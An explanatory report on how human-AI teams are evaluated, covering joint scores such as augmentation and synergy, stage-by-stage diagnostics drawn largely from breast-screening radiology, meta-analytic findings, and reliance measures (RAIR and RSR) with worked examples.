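# Joint scores and stage-by-stage diagnostics for human-AI team performance

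## What a human-AI team is and where it can fail

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems whose combined work produces one outcome. A typical example is a radiologist who reads a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), looks at what AI software has marked on it, and decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. Programmers who work with coding assistants and people who ask a chatbot medical questions also form such teams.

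Researchers measure these teams' performance in two ways. A joint score is a single number for the quality of the team's final outcome, such as the share of patients for whom the decision was right. A stage diagnostic measures one step between the task's inputs and that outcome, such as how often the radiologist keeps a correct opinion when the software contradicts it. Hospitals usually start with the joint score, to check whether the team does better than the radiologist alone (augmentation), or better than both the radiologist alone and the software alone (synergy). *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) calls synergy "complementarity". The joint score does not explain a bad result, however. A missed cancer can come from software that marked the wrong spot, a radiologist who overlooked a visible lump, or a tumour that did not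 show up in the image, and each of these needs a different remedy.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report on military uses of AI, sets a stricter standard for a team than the definition above. Members must depend on one another and act with some autonomy, so a soldier with a map does not qualify. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the team metaphor altogether because he thinks it will mislead users about what the software can do. He prefers words like "supertools". The report responds that calling a person and an AI system a team does not make them equal in authority or responsibility. This dispute matters less for measurement than the report's claim that a team's performance is not an aggregation of individual performances. If that is right, nobody can calculate how a radiologist and a program will do together from how each does alone, so someone has to measure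 the pair.

### From the scan to the score

In the basic case the work passes through six stages:

1. Information reaches the radiologist and the software. The two may not get the same information: the radiologist may know the patient's history, while the software has only the image.
2. The radiologist forms an initial judgement, the answer they would give before seeing any advice.
3. The software produces its advice, often a risk score with marks on the image.
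4. The radiologist interprets the advice, which means noticing it, working out what it means and weighing it against their own view.
5. The radiologist makes the final decision.
6. Someone observes the outcome and scores it, which can take months.

Clinics do not always follow this order. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes how the software can also replace one of the two radiologists who would otherwise both read a scan, or sort the scans by expected risk before anyone reads them. Sorting changes the first stage because a list of high-risk scans contains more cancers than an ordinary list, and a radiologist reading it may shift their threshold for raising an alarm without noticing. If the software's marks are on the screen from the start, the radiologist has no separate initial judgement to record unless a researcher asks for one first.

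People can get one part of a final decision right and another wrong. In the simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents (doctors in specialist training) gave each breast image a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for such findings, and separately chose how to manage the patient. When the AI estimate was wrong but residents still picked the right category, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases. A study that scored only the categories would have counted these cases as successes. Residents chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

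### Failures of the human, the environment and the AI

The National Academies' committee names human behaviour, the environment, the AI's blind spots, and the interplay between them as sources of uncertainty in a human-AI team. Breast screening is unusually well suited to telling these apart because of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. A joint score treats all interval cancers alike because each screening ended the same way, with an all-clear for a patient who turned out to have cancer.

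In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the scans of 46 such patients. They judged eight (17%) to be false negatives, which are human failures because the cancer was visible and the original readers missed it. In 19 scans (41%), the reviewers found nothing, even though they knew that a cancer had followed. These are failures of the environment, because the first stage had not delivered the information and more care at the second stage would not have helped. The remaining 19 scans showed faint signs that a radiologist might or might not have acted on.

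These proportions depend on who sorts the cancers and how. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists divided 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme into just two groups and put 68.9% in the group with no visible abnormality. The 41% from the 46 scans rises to 61%, closer to the Swiss figure, if cancers with only the faintest, "non-specific" signs are also counted as invisible. Hindsight probably inflates the count of human failures, because a reviewer who knows there is a cancer to find will see more than someone reading the same image on an ordinary working day.

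When a cancer is recorded as not visible on a scan, that can mean only that radiologists could not see it. The Norwegian review *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* covered 120 interval cancers to which an AI system had given its highest risk score. In 37 of them (31%), the system had marked the right place on a scan that the reviewers classed as a true negative. Some of these correct marks may be luck, because for cancers with non-specific signs or none, only 14 of 68 correct marks matched in both views of the breast, compared with 12 of 25 for the more visible cancers. The sample also leaves out every cancer to which the system gave a lower score. Still, the review suggests that some failures now attributed to the environment would be classified differently if a better reader were available.

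A team can also fail because of its environment, even when both members have done well in tests. The National Academies cite work by Beede and colleagues on a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The program matched human specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons the researchers discovered only in the field.

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports 18 missed cancers that show how the AI can fail. The patients had earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, small markers that doctors leave in the tissue. The software gave eight of the scans a low risk score. It gave the other ten an intermediate or elevated score, but marked the actual cancer in only three. In the other seven it marked a different part of the breast, and these are the clearest errors. The eight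 low scores are harder to judge, because those cancers may not have been visible on the scans at all. The study also shows that the sixth stage can be slow, since the diagnosis came a median of 239 days after the scan. Until then, any tally of results would have counted these patients as correct all-clears.

### Failures that belong to the interaction

Examining the human and the AI separately does not always explain what went wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in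 19 of 30 readings both times.

Both groups saw the same false marks, and without AI they did equally well on these scans. The difference between them therefore arose at the fourth stage, in what each group did with the advice, and not from the AI's error or the readers' unaided skill. With only nine readers, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the design isolates the stage where the groups differed. Testers at IDA, an American defence research institute, look for the source of a team's failure in a matching order. They first examine the abilities of the human and the machine, then what happens between them.

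Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced people. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. There was no real AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Part of this interaction failure therefore began in the environment, because the early correct suggestions gave the readers a reason to trust the later ones.

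People can also err in the opposite direction. In their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies describe both automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, and algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject what an algorithm offers. A subtler failure can occur without any bias for or against machines. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model correlation neglect, in which the human treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence although it rests partly on the same information as the human's own judgment. For example, if an odd shadow on a mammogram misleads both the radiologist and the software, the software's agreement adds very little evidence but makes the radiologist much more confident. The model is theoretical and does not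 show how often radiologists make this mistake.

A joint score over many cases can hide these failures. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of students and qualified radiographers, feedback from a fairly poor model improved accuracy overall, but in the cases where the model was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among radiographers.

### What counts as the environment

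The environment here means everything outside the human and the AI that affects the outcome. It includes the available information, the difficulty of the case, chance, the interface, the time allowed, the incentives and the scoring method.

This report treats the interface as part of the environment, but *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) counts usability as a property of the machine. If the software displays its risk score in small type at the edge of the screen and a hurried radiologist misses it, then under the paper's classification the machine failed, and its manufacturer should fix it. A hospital manager might say that the radiologist failed to look. This report counts the miss as a failure of the environment.

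Separating the environment from the person and the model is practical because a researcher can redesign the screen, double the reading time or change what the radiologist is paid for, leave the person and the model as they were, and see how the score changes. (Formal measures of the environment's part come later.) People choose these conditions, including how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour, though the word "environment" can suggest otherwise. Tracing a failure to the environment therefore means asking who set the conditions, which may be the hospital, the manufacturer or a regulator. The categories also overlap, since a radiologist's tiredness is a human factor even when the rota, which is part of the environment, caused it.

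### Origins in human factors research

Measuring such work by stages predates current AI and comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a designer can hand to a machine: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over each function to a different degree. For example, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram automates part of the analysis, while software that recommends calling the patient back automates part of the choice of action. The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate, but it also gave researchers a set of stages at which to measure performance. The paper also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing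 some of it.

Jamieson and Skraaning later agreed with Kaber, a fellow researcher, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The same caution applies to the six stages above, which mark points where researchers can take measurements and need not match the order in which a person thinks. A radiologist, for example, may glance at the advice, return to the image, and change their mind twice.

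The argument that a team's success does not show what caused it took shape in research on robots. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), one person had eight minutes to direct several simulated robots as they fetched objects from a maze. The joint score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. A low score might mean that the operator took too long to give instructions, that the robots chose bad routes when left alone, or that the operator attended to the wrong robot. So the researchers proposed measuring separately how long each interaction lasted, how long a robot could go without attention before its performance dropped too far, and how efficiently the operator divided attention among the robots. They noted that these measures are not independent, because a failure in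 the exchange between human and robot will often cause a failure in the robot's interaction with its surroundings, and vice versa.

A year later Pina and colleagues sorted the available measures into five classes: mission effectiveness, the machine's behaviour, the human's behaviour, the human states that precede behaviour (such as workload and fatigue), and collaboration. Donmez, Pina and Cummings (2008) explain in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics* that measuring mission effectiveness is not enough, because a mission can succeed through a poor process when people adapt to make up for flaws in the design. A good joint score can therefore hide a defect that will show up when the operator is too busy to compensate.

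Their rule of thumb was to take at least one measure from each class. When they checked their own laboratory's past experiments against it, they found that they had measured mission effectiveness and human behaviour fairly consistently, but had neglected attention and collaboration and had often collected redundant measures. Extra measures waste effort, and Donmez and colleagues note that each one raises the chance of finding an effect that is not there. Some measures also fail to capture what they are meant to. For example, operators who rate their own awareness of a situation cannot report what they have unknowingly overlooked.

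None of the five classes is for the environment, although Pina and colleagues insist that a team's performance makes sense only in the context of its mission, its task and the uncertainty around it. Ten years later, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) reviewed the field in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* and found no agreed set of benchmark measures. They grouped the measures they found under human, machine and team, again with no heading for the environment.

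## How joint scores are calculated and what they answer

To score a human-AI team, researchers need average results from three conditions: people doing the task alone (H), the AI doing it alone (A), and people doing it with the AI (T). All three should use the same cases and the same measure of success. Augmentation is T − H, and synergy is T minus the higher of H and A.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. Augmentation was therefore 14 percentage points, but synergy was −4 points because the AI alone did better than the team. The experimenters also ran a task with photographs of birds, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. People alone were right 81%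 of the time, the AI alone 73% and the team 90%, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points.

The most useful figure depends on the user's options. A travel website that can automate should compare T with A, and would do best to let the AI filter its reviews alone. A hospital whose doctors must by law make the final decision cannot let the AI decide alone, so it will find augmentation more useful.

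Synergy is also harder to establish. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, a small study of five cases, physicians alone scored 28.97 on average, the AI alone 33.80 and physicians with the AI 33.62. The gain over physicians alone is far too large to be chance. But the 0.18-point difference between the team and the AI could be chance (p = 0.79), and the AI's average comes from only five scores, so the study leaves open whether the physicians improved the AI's work or made it worse.

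Chance also slightly raises the score a team has to beat, because researchers pick the stronger of H and A after seeing the results. When the two are close, the higher one is partly higher by luck. A team that beats this score may still have done worse than it could have with the information it had. A separate measure, the rational benchmark, is used to measure that shortfall.

### What experiments have found on average

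Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers. Each paper had to be in English and report an original experiment in which people and an AI worked together. It also had to give numerical results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and include the design, the number of participants and the spread of the scores, or enough information to calculate the spread. These rules exclude any task that a person or an AI cannot do alone, even if the two can do it together.

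The 74 papers contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, since many experiments tested several set-ups or used several measures. The researchers converted each difference into Hedges' g to put accuracy, error and quality on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one condition did better than the other by half a standard deviation.

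| Comparison | Pooled g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks only | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human was stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

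On average, AI helped people, but the teams did worse than their better member would have done alone. The figure for augmentation may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments showing a gain over humans were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for synergy. Neither average reliably predicts how any one team will do. The researchers attribute 97.7% of the variation in the synergy results to real differences between the effects rather than to sampling error.

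In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, as a radiologist does when deciding whether to call a patient back. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The experiments do not establish synergy in creation tasks, because the interval includes zero. The difference between the two kinds of task is still statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. But only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and about 85% of the total came from decision tasks.

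The split by relative strength is larger. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler possibility is that people who are weaker than the AI face a harder test, even if they judge advice equally well. A stronger person can match the baseline by ignoring all advice, while a weaker person can match it only by following all of it. Results from the three conditions cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict the same pattern of scores.

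Experimental conditions may also have reduced synergy. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies gave participants this feedback. Synergy tended to be positive with feedback (g = 0.12) and negative without it (g = −0.17), but both estimates are compatible with zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten may explain the difference.

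### Results for generative AI

Most of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, covers generative AI separately. They used AI agents to find and select papers and extract the numbers, and they plan to keep updating the results. Their data release of 26 October 2026 contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

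This does not show that synergy has become rarer. The two intervals for synergy overlap, the studies are almost entirely different, and removing outlying experiments from the newer set changes its figure to −0.20. The newer inclusion rules also did not require a result for the AI alone, and most experimenters had not measured one. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes could therefore be used to test for synergy, so most of this research cannot show whether the person was needed.

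Synergy was higher where humans and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so this finding is weak evidence by itself, but it is worth testing in new experiments. The earlier meta-analysis provides little evidence on this question because only three of its experiments assigned subtasks in advance.

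AI agents extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each step themselves. A second AI, from another developer, checked its own samples and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. It agreed with 90% of the first-round selections and 83% of the final ones. Two AI systems can make the same mistake, though, and the researchers call their own checks a sanity check. The set includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those on sale in October 2026. For medicine, *From model failure to system harm* cites another 2026 meta-analysis, of people working with large language models, which found substantial uncertainty and possible benefits that depended on the task.

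### Counting the cost of errors and advice

Most of these scores weight all errors equally and ignore how long the team takes. Accuracy also understates differences near the top of the scale. An increase of one percentage point halves the number of errors when accuracy is 98%, but barely reduces it when accuracy is 60%. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask researchers to also report completion time, financial cost and the practical consequences of each type of error.

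Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, put several of these into one number. If p is the probability that an expert adopts the AI's advice over their own initial judgement, the expected loss on a case where the two disagree is

p × (loss from the AI's answer) + (1 − p) × (loss from the initial judgement) + α.

The loss from a right answer is zero. The loss from a wrong one can differ between false alarms and missed cases. The last term, α, is the loss from handling advice that contradicts the expert, mainly the time it takes to look again. When the AI agrees or gives no advice, only the loss from the initial judgement remains. The average over all cases is the total team loss, which is the loss from wrong decisions plus the loss from handling advice. The AI's added value is the loss of the expert working alone minus the total team loss.

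An example shows how much these costs matter. Suppose a radiologist examines the scans of 1,000 patients with symptoms, and the AI contradicts the radiologist's initial judgement in 200 cases.

| | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 10 | 14 |
| False alarms | 90 | 71 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Loss if every error costs 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Loss if every error costs 1 and every contradiction 0.1 | 100 | 105 |
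| Loss if a missed cancer costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | 190 | 211 |

The AI improves accuracy, and it also reduces the loss if all errors count equally and handling its advice adds nothing to the loss. If ten contradictions add as much to the loss as one error, a rate that Wolczynski and colleagues use in one of their case studies, the loss is lower without the AI. It is also lower without the AI if a missed cancer counts ten times as much as a false alarm, even when handling advice adds nothing.

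Wolczynski and colleagues ran simulations with data on heart disease, loan applications and staff departures. On the heart disease data, an AI trained only for its own accuracy was right 78% of the time. When it advised a simulated doctor who was right 83% of the time, it reduced the value of the doctor's work, even with no penalty for contradicting the doctor. It could also do so for a doctor who was less accurate than the AI, at 71%. Another AI, designed to stay silent when its advice was unlikely to be worthwhile, avoided these losses. The simulations show that a more accurate adviser can make a team worse off, but because no real doctors took part, they don't show how often this happens in clinics.

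The formula doesn't count the effort of reading advice that agrees with the radiologist, or any time that the AI saves. Someone must also choose the penalties for missed cancers, false alarms and contradictions, and a patient may weigh a missed cancer much more heavily than a hospital does. If a study publishes its counts of all three next to the total, readers can apply their own penalties.

### The case for scoring the team

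The best reason to use a joint score is that it measures what the buyer of an AI system cares about. A hospital buys software to improve decisions about patients. If radiologists notice and understand every mark on the screen but their decisions do not improve, the software has not served that purpose.

Joint scores also capture effects that testing each member separately misses, as the hotel-review and bird experiments show. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI as accurate as possible when working alone could make the team worse, because people found it hard to predict when a complex model would be wrong.

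For similar reasons, it is hard to raise a joint score by improving one step. Developers often add explanations to an AI's advice so that people can judge it better, but in the 2024 meta-analysis neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence had a significant effect on synergy. Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggests why. Synergy was clearly negative when participants got explanations but never learned which answers were right (g = −0.31), and tended to be positive when they got explanations and this feedback (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). Explanations may help only people who have had a chance to find out how reliable the AI is, and testing whether users understood an explanation would not reveal this. However, the newer synthesis for generative AI links explanations to greater augmentation.

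Augmentation is the easier of the two scores to inflate. People gain more from an AI that is better than they are, so a vendor can get a high score by recruiting weak participants. Testing the AI alone reveals this, because a weak human paired with a strong AI will rarely beat the AI. An average of either score can still hide rare, serious failures.

Kulveit and colleagues want the whole field to evaluate human-AI teams more often. They argue that most AI benchmarks compare an AI working alone with a human working alone, which pushes developers towards systems that replace people. Such tests give little credit for skills that matter in joint work, such as asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty. Their claim that benchmarks steer development this way is plausible, but they support it with economic argument and the history of AI research, and cite no experiment in which changing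 a benchmark changed what developers built.

They would keep tests of AI alone as the first of three tiers, because these are fast and cheap and can screen for basic ability. The second tier would use simulated humans in place of real ones while developers try out ways for humans and AI to work together. The third tier would be trials with real participants, for systems close to deployment or for setting a baseline in a new field.

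Testing teams is slow and expensive because researchers must get ethical approval, recruit people and pay them, whereas they can test a new model overnight with a fixed set of questions. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but think the benefits justify the expense. They also expect costs to fall if researchers share testing platforms, and they point to medicine, where an industry now recruits patients for clinical trials. The tiers also save money, since few models would reach the third.

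The second tier is the weak part of this reply. Kulveit and colleagues concede that humans simulated with language models probably show too little fatigue, too few cognitive biases and too little variety. Fatigue, bias and variety are among the main reasons real teams fail, so a design could pass the second tier easily and then perform poorly in a clinic. They recommend simulations only for early screening, so the cost objection still applies to any result a hospital would rely on.

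### How the team works together

The first benchmark Kulveit and colleagues propose would use real problems from open-source software projects and compare four conditions: a programmer alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Although they advocate team evaluation, they would collect more than a joint score. Besides the number of problems solved and the time taken, they would record how often programmers were right to accept or overrule the AI, and would test the programmers' unaided skill before and after.

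Two team conditions are useful because the same result can mean different things under different interaction protocols, the rules for who does what and when. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) show this in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* with a plan for trials on AI research tasks, which would use human-only, AI-only and mixed groups. They want to find out how far AI can automate AI development and whether people can still oversee the process.

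If the AI-only groups did best, that would suggest that companies could automate more of the work. If the mixed groups did best, humans would still be adding something, but the score would not show what. For example, if the AI writes the code and a researcher reviews it, a win for the mixed group suggests that human oversight still improves the results. If the researcher and the AI instead each take half of the experiments and never look at each other's work, the mixed group might win by the same margin, but that would be no evidence about oversight. Chan and colleagues therefore want researchers to fix the protocol in advance and to report each group's result as well as the differences between groups.

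They rate such trials as moderately feasible, because skilled programmers and machine-learning researchers are expensive to recruit. But adding an AI-only group to a study that already has human results costs very little, so its absence from most experiments on generative AI is hard to excuse. The choice of tasks also affects the result, since mixed teams have an advantage on vague, long-running problems and AI working alone has one on well-defined problems. The participants' skill matters too, and Chan and colleagues warn that this makes trials from different years difficult to compare. If the mixed groups' lead over AI shrank between two trials, the AI might have improved, or the second trial might have recruited less experienced researchers.

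## Comparing judgements before and after AI advice

To find out what produces a joint score, researchers can ask people for an initial judgement, show them the AI's advice and then ask for a final decision. This gives three answers for each case. In a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, each answer is either right or wrong.

### How the joint score breaks down

Cases fall into four groups, depending on whether the initial judgement and the advice were right. Let p11 be the share of cases in which both were right, p10 the share in which only the initial judgement was right, p01 the share in which only the advice was right, and p00 the share in which both were wrong. The first digit refers to the human and the second to the AI. The human's accuracy before seeing the advice is p11 + p10, and the AI's accuracy is p11 + p01.

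In a yes-or-no task, two right answers are the same answer, and so are two wrong ones. A person whose judgement matches the advice has little reason to change it, so the simplest assumption is that the team is right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. That leaves the cases where they disagree. When only the initial judgement was right, the team succeeds if the human keeps it, and the share of these cases in which that happens is the relative self-reliance (RSR). When only the advice was right, the team succeeds if the human adopts it, and the share in which that happens is the relative AI reliance (RAIR). Adding up the successes gives

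joint accuracy = p11 + p10 × RSR + p01 × RAIR.

Subtracting the human's accuracy gives augmentation, and subtracting the AI's gives the team's lead over the AI:

augmentation = p01 × RAIR − p10 × (1 − RSR)

lead over the AI = p10 × RSR − p01 × (1 − RAIR)

The first line compares the errors that people correct with the AI's help to the right judgements they give up. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed the two rates and gave a positive lead over the AI as the condition for synergy. That condition is sufficient only if the AI is at least as accurate as the human; otherwise, augmentation must also be positive.

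The formula has five unknowns: the two rates and three of the four shares (the fourth is whatever remains). A joint score gives one equation, and testing the human and the AI alone gives two more. Three equations are not enough to solve for five unknowns, so the causes of the score remain undetermined.

### Three teams with the same score

Each of the three invented teams below is right in 76% of cases. The either-right ceiling in the last row, 1 − p00, is the accuracy of a team that is right whenever the initial judgement or the advice is right.

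| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (p11) | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Only the initial judgement right (p10) | 25% | 5% | 4% |
| Only the advice right (p01) | 5% | 30% | 4% |
| Both wrong (p00) | 20% | 5% | 22% |
| RSR | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| RAIR | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Human alone | 75% | 65% | 74% |
| AI alone | 55% | 90% | 74% |
| Joint accuracy | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Either-right ceiling | 80% | 95% | 78% |

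Team A has a weak AI. When the human and the AI disagree, the human is right five times out of six, and the team's members handle these disagreements well. Handling them perfectly would add only four percentage points, so training people to judge the advice would help little, and the team needs a better AI.

In Team B the AI is right in six out of seven disagreements, but people adopt its correct advice only 40% of the time. Rejecting correct advice lowers the team's score by 18 points, while abandoning correct judgements for wrong advice lowers it by one. Practice with feedback might help people see how good the advice is. If the rules allow it, the organisation could also let the AI decide alone, which would score 90%.

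The human and the AI in Team C rarely disagree, and handling all their disagreements perfectly would gain two points. The team makes 24 errors per hundred cases, and in 22 of those both members were wrong. If they made their errors independently, both would be wrong in only about 7% of cases (26% of 26%), so something is making the same cases hard for both. We can't tell from the table what it is. The scans may lack information that anyone would need, which would call for another kind of image or the patient's history. Or both members may be misreading the same harmless shadow, which a second radiologist or a differently trained AI might catch. Distinguishing these explanations requires a test that changes the information available.

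Testing the AI alone would already reveal Team B's problem, because the AI beats the team by 14 points, but such tests do not always help. A hypothetical Team D has shares of 54%, 20%, 20% and 6%, in the order of the table, with an RSR of 0.60 and a RAIR of 0.50. Its people score 74% alone, its AI scores 74% alone and together they score 76%, the same as Team C. But Team D's ceiling is 94%, and nearly all its avoidable errors come from disagreements that people resolved wrongly. Someone who saw only the three averages would have no reason to treat the two teams differently.

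Even together, the four shares and the joint score do not show how people use advice. If Team D's RSR fell to 0.30 and its RAIR rose to 0.80, its members would follow the AI far more often, but the team would still score 76%. Schoeffer's *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* makes the same point about attempts to improve teams. Two changes to a system can raise accuracy equally, one by making people follow the AI more and the other by making them follow it less.

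Reaching the ceiling would require knowing which of two conflicting answers is right, and nobody knows that during the work. Even worthless advice raises the ceiling. If a radiologist who is right 75% of the time gets advice from a coin toss, the coin will be right in half of the cases the radiologist gets wrong, which puts the ceiling at 87.5%. The radiologist could not reach that figure, because nothing distinguishes the coin's right answers from its wrong ones. A low ceiling therefore rules out a large gain from better use of the advice, but a high ceiling may be unreachable.

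### Measuring the two rates

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Each participant read a review, classified it and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer. Half also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. Everyone practised on two reviews with feedback, then classified 16 without feedback and earned 12 cents for each correct answer on top of the basic fee. The researchers excluded one person who failed a check.

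| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of initial judgements | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The explanations raised RAIR, though only just significantly (p = 0.05), and did not detectably change RSR (p = 0.54). Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither group achieved synergy. However, the change in accuracy from initial judgement to final decision did differ, with a fall of 1.6 points without explanations and a rise of 2.5 points with them (p = 0.02). Measuring both steps revealed an effect that was not detectable from the joint score alone.

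Without explanations, participants gave up a right judgement for wrong advice 28% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%) and adopted right advice 30% of the time. These similar rates suggest that they were reluctant to change their answers, whether or not the advice was good. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the high RSR to mean that participants could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, the rates were 31% and 39%, and the wider gap is a small sign of discernment.

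The sum of the two rates is a quick check for this. If people follow contradictory advice equally often whether it is right or wrong, RAIR and RSR add up to 1, and the team's accuracy falls between the human's and the AI's, so the team cannot achieve synergy. As Schoeffer also notes, these people can still improve the joint score by more often following an AI that is more accurate than they are, without getting better at spotting its errors. Either rate by itself mixes how often people follow the AI (the source of reliance loss) with whether they follow it in the right cases (the source of discrimination loss).

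For example, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only showed which features mattered, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The examples may just have made people more willing to agree with the AI, so a developer who looked only at RAIR could wrongly call them a success. Both estimates are imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 32.9% for the gain in RAIR and 1.0% to 24.6% for the drop in RSR.

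The hotel-review AI was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose eight reviews it got right and eight it got wrong for each participant. This gave them enough wrong advice to study but made the joint score unrepresentative of ordinary use. The formula can roughly correct for this. If the rates without explanations stayed the same, and the human and the AI made their errors independently, a team using the AI at its usual accuracy would be right about 65% of the time, well below the AI alone. But the rates might change, because people who see fewer errors may follow the advice more readily.

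### A biased adviser

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used the same method to study how people respond to an AI with a systematic bias. They asked 46 people without medical training to decide from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Every participant worked with two AI systems. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, so it diagnosed dengue too often. For each system they selected 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses, which kept the accuracy that participants saw at 50%.

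With the balanced system, RAIR averaged 0.55 and RSR 0.58. With the biased one, RAIR fell to 0.12 and RSR rose to 0.75. The researchers suggest that people noticed the bias and stopped relying on the AI, even when it was right.

This cannot be the whole explanation. With the biased system, people gave up correct judgements in 25% of the cases where the advice was wrong, but adopted correct advice in only 12% of the cases where they were wrong themselves. Greater wariness of the AI alone would not explain why they followed it more often when it was wrong. The choice of patients may have contributed. Dengue was heavily overrepresented in the cases for the biased system, while the instructions described it as very rare in Europe. Rejecting a diagnosis of dengue was sensible given what participants knew, but it lowered their RAIR whenever the patient did have the disease. RAIR and RSR are based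 on how decisions turned out, so a reasonable decision can count as a mistake.

The formula also fails when there are three possible answers. If a patient has a cold, a person may say influenza while the AI says dengue, so they disagree even though both are wrong. The person may then reconsider and pick the right answer. People can also change their answer in a yes-or-no task if an explanation makes them doubt an answer that the AI shares. To account for these changes, researchers can add the share of both-wrong cases that people correct and subtract the share of both-right cases that they change to a wrong answer. If both shares are close to zero, the simple formula is safe to use.

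### What agreement hides

RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the initial judgement and the advice were both right or both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because the person's final answer could be the same whether they relied on the AI, on their own judgement or on both. For example, a person may think a review is fake, hear that the AI agrees and answer "fake".

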